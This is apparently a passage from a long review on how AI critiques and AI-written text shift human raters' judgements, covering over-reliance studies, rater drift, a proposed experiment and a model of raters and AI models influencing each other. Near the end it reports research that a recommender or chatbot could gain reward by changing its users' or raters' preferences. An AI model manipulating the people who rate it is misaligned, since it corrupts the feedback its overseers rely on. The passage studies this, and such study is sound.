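AI critics have improved a great deal since then. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes from public projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. AI reviewers did much worse on a company's private code and still struggled with bugs that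 can't be understood from the changed lines alone.

A better critic leaves fewer flaws for people to find, so a narrower search should do less harm overall. But reviewers who have seen the critic miss almost nothing for weeks have little reason to keep looking for flaws themselves.

### Faulty marks on mammograms

Melina Kunar of the University of Warwick and her colleagues studied a similar problem in breast-cancer screening. In their experiments, people without medical training, mostly students, learn to recognise a few tumours that the researchers pasted into real breast X-rays. A computer mark, usually a red box, shows where a tumour might be. The mark is sometimes in the wrong place, or missing when there is a tumour.

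*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes earlier work by Kunar's group in which faulty marks made participants miss more tumours than people who had no computer help. This result meets the strict definition of over-reliance. A mark on a healthy image also made participants more likely to report a tumour that wasn't there.

This result might not apply to written comments, because a red box is hard to ignore, whereas a rater has to read a critique. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with a short message beside the image, such as "Cancer Present". On average, participants still missed more tumours when the computer failed to report them. The difference was larger when every image came with a message, so that a tumour the computer had overlooked might be labelled "Cancer Absent". By analogy,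 a critique that calls the rest of an answer sound could do more harm than one that only lists problems. But every participant worked with messages, so the experiment can't show that they did worse than they would have without them.

Participants also made these judgements very quickly, averaging less than two seconds per image in one of Kunar and Watson's experiments. Someone who spends an hour on a code review has more opportunity to look beyond the first suggestion, although the developers in Tufano's study seem to have made limited use of that opportunity.

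### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated the parts of a critique, such as evidence, argument and conclusion, in a large fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited online judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. To help them, the researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

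Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, since these are the ones on which a developer would most want a person's judgement. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of them, and people working alone did better.

The researchers divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right under the main conditions.

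| Help shown | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45%* | 69.8% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46%* | no clear change |
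| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

*Estimated from the overall accuracy or from the published regression results.

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They raised it when the AI fact-checker was right and didn't lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. Raters in this group never saw the fact-checker's verdict, so "wrong" means it had drawn the wrong conclusion from its research. The quotes could still be useful in those cases, because a person can read the same passage and reach a better conclusion.

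Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not clearly different from unaided raters' accuracy, which could hide the harm from a developer who looked only at the overall figure. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing only a verdict seemed to do less harm, and the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

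The two opposing arguments did not clearly help or mislead raters. Together they were about twice as long as the next longest form of help, so raters may have ignored them.

Like pre-labels, verdicts can still help on average, here as long as the AI is right slightly more than half the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help did better than the quotes on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. But where the fact-checker was most confident, it was also more accurate than the raters it was helping, so there was less reason to ask them.

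Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was highly confident and sent the 280 doubtful sentences to raters who saw the quotes. With majority voting among the raters, this system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for raters without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, and many of the raters who saw quotes had practised in earlier rounds.

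### Help that harms practised raters

The researchers later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who were by then more experienced. Unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotes no longer gave a clear benefit. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including verdicts and confidence, had about 27% lower odds of being right than unaided raters.

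One explanation is that better raters lose more accuracy by following the AI. Suppose raters adopt the AI's verdict on a random half of the difficult sentences, where it is right 60% of the time. A rater who is right 67% of the time on her own falls to 63.5%, while one who is right 80% falls to 70%. Real raters don't follow the AI at random, but the same advice can help a beginner and hurt someone with more skill.

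Practice may not explain the whole change, because the comparison is between rounds that drew on a shared pool of raters. If less able raters dropped out between rounds, average accuracy would have risen even if nobody improved. The improvement also can't be attributed to the AI, since raters had practised both with and without its help. But the result means a developer can't test a critique once on new raters and assume it will help them a year later.

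### Judging first and seeing the critique later

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the code themselves before seeing the AI's review. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this order on mammograms. Twenty participants judged 1,000 images with the computer's marks visible from the start. In another session, they judged each image without marks, then saw it again with any marks the computer had made and could change their answer. They missed fewer tumours when they judged before seeing the marks, especially when the marks were wrong, without raising more false alarms. Some of the benefit may have come from looking at each image twice, since no group took a second look without marks.

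American regulators already require radiologists to read a mammogram unaided before they use computer marks. One objection is that readers take less care the first time because they know the marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who expected to see marks later looked at less of the image on their first search than people who expected no help. In her own experiment, any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit of judging first. A developer could reduce this effect by showing critiques on a random subset of items, so that raters never know whether help will follow.

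In another of Kunar's experiments, participants could choose whether to see the marks, and they asked for them on only 34% of images. They missed more tumours than when the marks appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Optional help may protect raters' independence mainly because they often don't use it.

Warnings take less effort, but they seem to be a weak remedy. Kunar and Watson found that telling participants the marks could make them miss a tumour had no measurable effect. A much stronger warning, that the marks were often incorrect and should be ignored, reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it. When tumours were rarer, this stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Jain and colleagues also warned their raters that the AI could be misleading, and still found over-reliance. A bonus for accuracy, equal to an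 hour's pay, did not reduce it either.

Removing the verdict is harder when raters judge style. A fact-checker can show a quote from a medical website and let the rater decide whether a claim about caffeine is true, but there is no similar source to consult on whether a paragraph about sleep is clear. Highlighting a sentence without criticising it might be the nearest equivalent, but this would still draw the rater's attention to that sentence. Asking for a rating before showing the critique looks like the better remedy for judgements of clarity or tone. It also lets the developer record the rater's opinion before the AI influences her.

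## Studies that test the same raters repeatedly

If AI output lastingly changes a rater's criteria, she should later judge the same texts differently, even without AI help. Researchers can test this directly with a repeated control item, an unchanged text that she rates again after weeks or months. Few have done this with people who work with AI. The best such study found a shift too small to distinguish from chance, and the most striking sign of a lasting effect comes from comparing groups that may have differed from the start.

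### How often people repeat their own choices

People contradict themselves even when nothing relevant has happened between the two judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their first choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other cases may have been ties rather than reversals, because participants could also say that the answers were about the same.

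A stable taste can produce the same figure. Suppose a rater mildly prefers bulleted sleep advice and picks it over the paragraph 80% of the time. She will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so one reversal is very weak evidence that her taste has changed. Across many choices, random reversals should go in both directions equally often, while a growing taste for bullets should produce more switches towards the bulleted version than away from it.

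Some ratings may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study of political surveys in which people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues. They expect this problem mainly with contested judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority judgement on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

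Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding unstable responses or giving them less weight. That is sensible if the instability is noise, but a rater whose taste has changed also looks inconsistent, so a company that dropped such raters would also lose the evidence of drift.

People can also change a rating because they have learned something about the text. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated answers from their own chatbot conversations and rated them again about 44 hours later. Their trust in the answers changed most clearly. Between the two ratings, some had run the code or cooked the recipe they were given, and others had checked the answer elsewhere. Their trust may therefore have changed even if their idea of a good answer did not.

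### Research ideas rated twice at Duke

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) studied 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher completed two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. In each survey, they rated seven research ideas from 0 to 10 for overall quality and on eight criteria such as originality and clarity. GPT-4o generated six of the ideas. The seventh came from a published paper close to the researcher's field and was the same in both surveys, but the researchers did not know that an idea would be repeated.

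A model had condensed each paper into the same template as the AI ideas, to hide which was which. The control item therefore tested how people judged a human idea, not human prose.

Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune the system that selected the AI ideas. In the second wave, the AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher. Without a control item, this would look like a modest success for the tuning. But the unchanged human idea had also gone up, by 0.44 points:

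change in AI ideas − change in control idea = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

The published figure, from unrounded data, is −0.156 (95% confidence interval −0.766 to 0.454). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain disappeared once they allowed for drift in the researchers' standards. That conclusion is too firm because the interval also includes the full 0.29 points, so the tuning may have worked. Each person's correction also depends on how they rated a single idea.

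The rise of 0.44 points was not statistically significant either (confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.121). The p-value ranged from 0.036 to 0.226 when Zhang and colleagues removed outliers in different ways. The word "drifts" in the paper's title therefore overstates the evidence for an average shift.

The study gives much better evidence that individual ratings are unstable. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 means everyone repeats their rating exactly. A single researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change wasn't just noise. Clarity, the criterion closest to writing style, was rated the least consistently of the eight criteria (0.28, compared with 0.63 for social and legal acceptability).

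Such noisy ratings require a large sample. Individual changes in the control idea's rating had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the average rise was 0.198 standard deviations. The number of people needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.198)² ≈ 200

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection (power). With 63 people, that chance was only about one in three, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the researchers' standards stayed the same.

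Other results from the study weakly suggest that any general shift was smaller than 0.44 points. A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by an average of only 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51). In the main group, an average of 2.78 of the six AI ideas also appeared in both waves. Ratings rose by 0.57 points between waves for the AI ideas that appeared only once and by 0.29 points for all the AI ideas, which implies that ratings of the repeated ones barely moved. This inference is rough because the number of repeats differed from person to person. But if it is right, the researchers didn't become more generous in general, and subtracting the human idea's rise from the AI ideas' ratings overcorrects.

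The cause of the rise is unknown, because everyone in the study saw AI ideas. A comparison group that rated only human ideas could have shown whether the AI ideas contributed. The researchers rated the human ideas well above the AI ones, so a first survey full of weaker AI ideas may have made the human idea look better the next time. Or they may have understood it better on a second reading, or read new papers in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues checked the order of the ideas, the quality of the ideas just before the control, the time between waves, the time of day and whether the rater was a professor, but none of these clearly explained the changes.

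They also tested directly whether people's criteria had changed. They used a regression to estimate how much each of the eight ratings contributed to the overall rating, and found no detectable change in any of these weights between waves. Applicability and clarity counted most, and how far an idea broke with existing thinking hardly counted.

This is mildly reassuring, since adopting a new criterion means changing the weights. But three weeks and a dozen AI ideas are very little exposure compared with a year of full-time rating. The weights are also group averages, so if some people came to care more about clarity and others less, the changes would cancel out. And the eight criteria didn't include length, headings or wording, where model style would most likely have an effect.

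### Raters who had worked with AI critiques

Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, report the clearest sign of carry-over in ratings. In 2023 they asked people with degrees in climate-related fields to rate chatbot answers to 300 questions about climate change on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The raters normally saw a GPT-4 critique for each quality.

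Bulian and colleagues also had two groups rate GPT-4's answers without critiques. One group had never worked with AI critiques, and the other had seen them in earlier studies but never for these answers. The table gives the average scores.

| Quality | Never saw critiques | Saw critiques earlier, none now | Critiques on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.45 | 4.59 | 4.35 |
| Clarity | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
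| Correct language | 4.74 | 4.66 | 4.38 |
| Neutral tone | 4.35 | 3.24 | 3.26 |
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |

The previously assisted raters found more problems than the never-assisted raters, though fewer than the raters who could see critiques. On completeness, the gap between previously assisted and never-assisted raters was about 60% as large as the gap between never-assisted raters and those who could see critiques. On tone, the two gaps were the same size. The previously assisted raters gave slightly higher scores for style and clarity, so they weren't harsher about everything.

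Bulian and colleagues think the raters had learned from the critiques and become better at the job. Another of their experiments supports part of this explanation. They wrote 30 answers with one known flaw each and had three raters judge every answer. At least two of the three raters noticed the flaw in 77% of the answers when they had critiques and in 60% when they didn't. So GPT-4's critiques pointed to real flaws, and a person could learn to spot similar ones. But this experiment didn't compare previously assisted raters with never-assisted ones, so it can't show whether the previously assisted raters' extra complaints were justified.

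The raters may instead have adopted GPT-4's standard for a complete answer. One question in the study was how much cows contribute to climate change. The answer explained that cattle produce methane and gave livestock's share of emissions as about 5.5%. GPT-4's critique was that the answer did not mention ways to reduce emissions, such as eating less meat, though the question was not about reducing emissions. A rater who reads many critiques like this might start to expect every climate answer to include solutions. She would then give lower ratings to answers without them, even though those answers may be no worse.

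The instructions for the critiques make this more plausible. Bulian and colleagues told GPT-4 to disagree with a statement such as "The answer is accurate" unless it fully agreed, so raters saw many objections. The answers were supposed to be three or four sentences long, and almost any answer of that length leaves something out.

The drop in the tone scores is harder to explain by knowledge alone. A rater could learn from a critique that scientists are uncertain about some effect, and later notice when another answer ignores this. Whether an answer sounds neutral depends more on what she counts as persuading rather than explaining. The critiques may have taught her to notice persuasive phrases, or led her to count more phrases as persuasive.

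Researchers could test whether previously assisted raters have learned to notice omissions or have just become stricter by giving them and never-assisted raters answers that experts had already sorted into complete and incomplete. Suppose never-assisted raters mark down 40% of the incomplete answers and 10% of the complete ones. If previously assisted raters mark down 70% and 10%, they have become better at noticing omissions. If they instead mark down 70% and 40%, they have mostly become stricter with all answers.

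The groups may also have differed before anyone saw a critique. Bulian and colleagues don't describe randomly assigning raters to the groups, and the people who stayed for several studies may have been stricter or more conscientious to begin with. They describe a pool of only 32 raters, so a few strict individuals could have lowered a group's average. The previously assisted raters also had more practice, which may improve ratings by itself, as Google DeepMind's fact-checking study suggested. A fair comparison would include people who had rated as many answers without critiques.

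Even with these problems, gaps of around a full point on a five-point scale are large. For selection to explain the gaps entirely, the never-assisted and previously assisted groups would have had to be very different. The earlier critiques probably had some lasting effect on how people rated, but it is unclear how much of that effect was learning.

### Criteria that change during grading

Researchers have also observed raters changing their criteria within a single session. *Who Validates the Validators?*, which introduced the term "criteria drift", describes nine practitioners, including software developers, who graded GPT-3.5's attempts to extract well-known names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, though the software didn't let them add any while grading. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit the model's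 behavior.

For example, two participants wanted every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. Their standard moved towards what the model could do, but the change might still be sensible, since the original rule may have been too strict for messy tweets.

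One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. Ratings can therefore stay the same even when a rater has changed their mind. Repeated control items have the same problem, because a rater who remembers their first answer may feel obliged to repeat it.

*Who Validates the Validators?* suggests that even with more grading time, people's criteria would keep changing as they saw new outputs. It compares this with teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing their students' common mistakes.

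*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* looks more closely at the kind of criteria people add. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, first after reading only the question and again after reading three chatbot answers. None listed a criterion about visual formatting before seeing the answers. Afterwards, the dietitians added an average of 1.4 such criteria each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian wrote that the answer should have a bulleted list of foods under its recommendations.

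Of the studies that follow the same people, this one comes closest to observing them adopt the chatbot format. But the experts had been asked to refine their lists, and any written answer would probably have made them think about layout. The ordinary users, who had no professional training, listed formatting criteria before they saw any answers. The experts may have taken clear layout for granted until they saw some. A comparison group that read plain answers written by humans would show whether bulleted answers make people ask for bullets.

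The experts also wrote criteria to exclude things they had seen in the AI answers. A dietitian ruled out the term "glycemic index", and a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step instead of continuing through the solution. Seeing AI answers can therefore lead people to reject some features of those answers as well as adopt others. Neither study had participants return later to judge new texts, so nobody knows how long the new criteria lasted.

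### How to measure drift towards model style

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether raters' preferences drift towards model style. Such a test would need fixed pairs of texts that differ in only one feature. Pairs that differ only in their use of lists are easy to make, because the same sentences can appear as a paragraph in one version and as bullet points in the other. Twenty such pairs might cover topics from sleep to tax returns.

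Pairs that differ only in vocabulary are harder to make, since changing a word can change the meaning. Juzek and Ward came close with their pairs of medical abstracts. They say an ideal version of their test would use tens of thousands of pairs, because uncontrolled differences between two texts add noise that can hide a real preference.

Researchers would first have every rater choose between the two versions in each pair, then randomly split the raters into two groups. For a month, both groups would rate chatbot answers for the same number of hours. One group would see answers with headings and lists, and the other would see the same content in plain paragraphs. Both groups would then judge the same fixed pairs again without AI help, ideally once after a week and once after several months. Because both groups would rate the same content for the same amount of time, practice and new knowledge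 should affect them about equally.

The analysis is a regression with one row for each choice:

List = b₀ + b₁ × Exposed + b₂ × After + b₃ × (Exposed × After) + error

"List" is 1 if the rater picks the list version and 0 if she picks the paragraph. "Exposed" is 1 for raters in the group that saw formatted answers, and "After" is 1 for choices made after the month of rating. The coefficient b₃ is the effect of exposure. Suppose the results are as follows:

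| Group | Chose the list before | Chose the list after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 52% | 60% | +8 points |
| Unexposed | 52% | 54% | +2 points |

Here b₀ is 0.52, b₁ is 0 because the groups start out equal, and b₂ is 0.02. The effect of exposure, b₃, is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Without the unexposed group, a researcher would have attributed all 8 points to exposure.

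The 6-point difference would matter for a reward model. A model trained on the unexposed raters' final choices would score the list version ln(0.54 / 0.46) = 0.16 higher than the paragraph. One trained on the exposed raters' choices would score the list ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 higher, a gap about two and a half times as large.

The experiment would be feasible to run. Suppose that, apart from any effect of exposure, 32% of choices flip on a second judgement, as the 68% agreement after three days would suggest. With 20 pairs, the change in one rater's share of list choices would then have a standard deviation of about 12.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, each group would need about

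2 × (2.8 × 12.6 / 6)² ≈ 70 people

If exposure affected some raters much more than others, each group might need well over 100 raters, plus extras to allow for dropouts. The regression would also have to account for each rater making many choices and each pair appearing many times, or the result would look more certain than it is.

Asking several questions per person is important. Zhang and colleagues used only one control idea because their surveys already took 20 to 30 minutes, and acknowledge that more would have given better estimates. Choosing between two short texts takes much less time than rating a research idea on nine scales. Pairs also help if a rater becomes stricter about everything, because she would mark down both versions and might still choose the same one.

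Raters may remember their earlier choices, so researchers could mix new pairs with old ones in the second session. They could prepare 40 pairs and randomly choose which 20 each rater sees in the first session. If raters later favored lists in the new pairs but not in the old ones, the difference would probably be due to memory or a wish to be consistent.

### What else could make ratings change

A company that doesn't want to run an experiment could include fixed pairs in its raters' ordinary work. If 300 raters judged ten pairs each and repeated them six months later, random reversals would give the average change a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and differences between raters would make it somewhat larger. The company could detect a change in preferences this way, but it couldn't tell whether AI had caused it.

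To tell whether raters have changed their minds, the company would have to follow the same people. Suppose half of its raters pick lists 44% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 52%. If the first half leave and their replacements pick lists 60% of the time, the average rises to 60% although nobody has changed their mind. Dropouts can cause the same problem within an experiment. People who hate bullet points may be more likely to quit after a month of reading them, and the exposed raters who remain will then seem to have grown fonder of lists. Researchers should try to retest everyone they assigned to a group, including those who stopped early.

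Improvements in the models are another problem. If raters see answers from the latest model each time, lists might win more often because newer models put better content in them. Keeping the texts fixed prevents this, but raters can still compare an old text with better ones they have seen since, which may be why Arena's voters became harsher about the same models. An unexposed group helps because its members see new models come out over the same year.

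The task and the rating form also have to stay the same. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots in three rounds, and report that the evaluators relied more and more on surface features such as fluency. But the researchers deliberately changed the tasks and the rating forms from round to round. The evaluators may have relied more on fluency because the later tasks were harder, not because months of reading chatbot answers had changed how they judged.

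People with no exposure to AI output are also hard to find. Almost everyone in the comparison group will read chatbot answers at home or at work, so the experiment would measure only the effect of an extra month of exposure. That effect could be close to zero even if AI had changed people's taste, because most of the change may have happened when they first started using chatbots. Raters with no earlier exposure would be better for testing for that early change, if researchers could recruit enough of them.

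The average could also be near zero because raters changed in opposite directions. Some might come to expect bullet points while others tire of them. If half of the exposed group moved 10 points towards lists and the other half moved 10 points away, b₃ would be zero. Researchers should therefore also check whether individual changes vary more in the exposed group than in the unexposed one.

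## A mathematical model of raters and AI models influencing each other

An experiment with lists and paragraphs could show how far a month of exposure shifts raters' judgments. For AI training, it also matters whether these shifts add up when each new AI model learns from raters influenced by the previous one. The simple mathematical model below shows when they would. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

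### One generation at a time

Take a single style feature, such as the number of headings in a page-long answer. Let h be the number raters consider ideal and m the number the current AI model uses. Because training can turn a mild preference into a habit, the model overshoots the raters' ideal by some amount b:

m = h + b

Raters then spend time with the new model and move a fraction a of the way towards its style. Books, newspapers and other human writing pull them back towards h*, the ideal that human-written material alone would sustain, and they cover a fraction k of that distance. Their ideal in the next generation is

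next h = h + a(m − h) + k(h* − h) = h + ab + k(h* − h)

A generation here is one round of collecting ratings, training a model and releasing it.

Suppose raters' ideal starts at h* = 2 headings, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The first model uses 2.5 headings. Raters move a fifth of the way towards it, so their ideal becomes 2.1, and the next model uses 2.6. The table shows how far the ideal moves from h* for three strengths of the pull back towards h*.

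| Generations | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Limit | none | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The first step is the same in every column, so a study of one generation could not show which column applies. After n generations the shift is (ab/k)(1 − (1 − k)ⁿ), which approaches ab/k. If AI text pulls raters more strongly than human text does (a > k), that limit is larger than b, and raters end up wanting more headings than the first model gave them. If b is zero, their preferences don't change, however impressionable they are, because the model only shows them what they already wanted.

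Retraining lets the shifts build up. If the developer kept the first model forever, raters would drift towards a fixed target, and their shift would stop at ab/(a + k). With k = 0.1, they would shift by 0.33 headings, compared with 1.0 under retraining. Even with k = 0, they could not shift by more than 0.5, the amount by which the first model overshot.

Real overshoot is unlikely to stay constant. Developers correct for length and formatting when users complain, which lowers b. Overshoot could also change abruptly, because *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that a small change in a reward model can produce a large change in the assistant trained on it.

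### Why agreement can't reveal the drift

In every column of the table, the distance between the model and the raters' ideal stays at b. So a developer who asks raters how close each new model is to their ideal will get the same answer in the tenth generation as in the first.

Comparing the models with human text could even mislead the developer. Suppose raters also judge a fixed human-written answer that has two headings and otherwise matches the model's answer. At first the human answer matches their ideal, while the model's answer is half a heading off. With k = 0, their ideal reaches 2.5 after five generations, so both answers are half a heading off. From then on the AI answer is closer. The developer might conclude that AI had overtaken human writers in style, although the human text hasn't changed and the latest model overshoots as much as the first one did. With k = 0.1 this reversal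 happens in the seventh generation, and with k = 0.4 it never happens.

Computer scientists call the general problem performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) describes "performatively stable" models, which fit the data resulting from their own use as well as possible, so retraining leaves them unchanged. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that the stable model can be much worse than the best available one. In the example with k = 0.1, raters settle at an ideal of three headings, and the developer could not tell from their new ratings that they once wanted two.

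### When people turn away from AI style

Some people react to AI style by avoiding it, which corresponds to a negative value of a. With a = −0.2, b = 0.5 and k = 0, the raters' ideal falls by 0.1 headings per generation. The models also use fewer headings each generation, because they learn from the same raters. After ten generations, raters want one heading, fewer than human writers had been using, and the models use 1.5. Because the models still use more headings than raters want, the raters' ideal keeps falling.

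Mezeklieva's experiment, in which people edited news articles to sound less like AI, was a chase of this kind. Each of its 21 chains had five people, all native English speakers, and began with a GPT-5.2 article of about 200 words. Participants saw two examples of the AI's supposed current style, then edited the article to convince an imaginary professor and explained each edit. GPT-5.2 then made similar changes to other articles, which became the examples for the next person in the chain.

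No chain ended early, which would have required two people in a row to judge their own edits unsuccessful. Five people reported failure, three of them in the last round, so the task may have been getting harder. Three of the five had made no edits.

The texts' score for lexical diversity, which reflects how long a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, fell steadily by about 10 points per round. The articles' starting scores ranged from roughly 115 to 290, and the highest fell fastest. Sentence structure showed no clear change. Errors became somewhat more common early on, but that could be chance.

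This looks like the recursion with a negative a, but the experiment can't establish that. Each person edited the previous person's version, so small simplifications would have accumulated even if the AI examples had never changed. Mezeklieva suggests adding a comparison group with an unchanging AI. She also thinks people may have simplified because it was easiest in the time they had. They edited texts instead of rating them, so the results don't show what they would have rewarded as raters.

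Avoiding AI style doesn't necessarily make writing more distinctive. Mezeklieva cites research that found AI text less varied in vocabulary than human writing taken as a whole. By choosing plainer and more repetitive words, her participants may have made their vocabulary more like that of AI text while trying to avoid other features of AI style.

Another complication is that people seem to react to a model's reputation, which can outlast the model by years. GPT-5 underuses "delve", so b is now negative for that word. If people simply moved away from the current model, they should be starting to say "delve" more, but Mezeklieva notes that they still associate it with AI.

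### How published theories compare

Wei and colleagues have published the closest model. In it, users pick their favourite among several outputs, and the developer trains the next model on these picks, with or without some real data. Users' preferences then move a small fraction of the way towards the new model's average output. Wei and colleagues prove that training on picks alone can lock in whatever has a large enough head start. With enough real data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

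One test of this used an image generator and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes. When the generator trained only on images the users picked, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, the output shifted towards cats instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten types of image stayed about equally common.

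Changing tastes contributed little to the aeroplanes' takeover in these simulations, though. Preferences changed in much the same way whether or not the aeroplanes took over, and making users adapt 30 times faster slowed the takeover at first. People with a fixed liking for aeroplanes could produce much the same result by picking them repeatedly. If a similar process operates in chatbots, models could converge on one style without changing anyone's criteria.

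The mathematical guarantee is also much narrower than the simulations suggest. With the settings Wei and colleagues used, their condition holds only if fewer than about one in ten billion training examples are users' picks. They acknowledge that it is a worst case. The evidence that 10% is safe therefore comes from the simulations rather than the proof.

Real data can play the same role in the headings example. Suppose the developer aims halfway between the raters' ideal and h*, and the model overshoots that target by b. Even with k = 0, the raters' ideal then follows the same path as in the k = 0.1 column, levelling off one heading above h*. But the gap between the model and that ideal now shrinks from 0.5 towards zero, so raters would report that the models suited them better and better while their own standard was drifting.

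Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model beliefs instead of tastes. An AI learns from many users and the users learn from the AI, but each side treats the other as an independent source. Users therefore hear their own opinions back and count them as new evidence. If the AI gives each user's view a weight λ₁ and users give the AI's view a weight λ₂, the group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

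number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The condition doesn't apply directly to style, because there is no correct number of headings, for example. But developers make the same mistake if they treat new ratings as independent of the model output that raters have been reading.

In the recursion, the developer gains nothing from the drift. More worryingly, a recommender system, which chooses what people see in a feed, can gain from changing its users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a simulation. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next click. Judged by the users' initial preferences, however,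 its choices scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the simpler system's. Engagement was higher partly because the users' preferences had changed.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users to be influenced in this way, so the result shows that such influence is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the concern to AI training in general and argues that existing methods may reward questionable influence on people. A chatbot trained with such methods could learn to make raters easier to please, which could change their standards faster than the accidental drift in the headings example.

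Other researchers model preferences as changing for reasons outside the system. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) give older ratings less weight. In some of their tests, a rating counted half as much after about 14 time steps. To simulate changing preferences, they gradually replaced American survey answers with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Their method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for methods that weighted all ratings equally.

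Discounting old ratings is the right approach if people have changed their minds for their own reasons. If AI has changed their minds, discounting gives less weight to the ratings closest to h*. In the headings example with k = 0, a developer who trains only on the newest ratings moves the ideal by 1.0 in ten generations, while one who averages all the ratings so far moves it by about 0.68.

### Which of the numbers anyone has measured

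The overshoot b has the best evidence, although most of it is indirect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested pairs of answers designed to isolate features such as wordiness. Trained preference models favoured these features (a correlation of +0.36 with their choices), while people, if anything, slightly disliked them (−0.12). This makes a positive b likely, but doesn't show how much wordier the finished chatbot becomes. Counts of AI-typical words don't isolate b, because they measure the distance between AI text and human text (m − h*), which includes any drift in the raters. To measure b, researchers would have to show raters versions of an answer with different amounts of a feature, then compare the amount raters like best with the amount the model produces.

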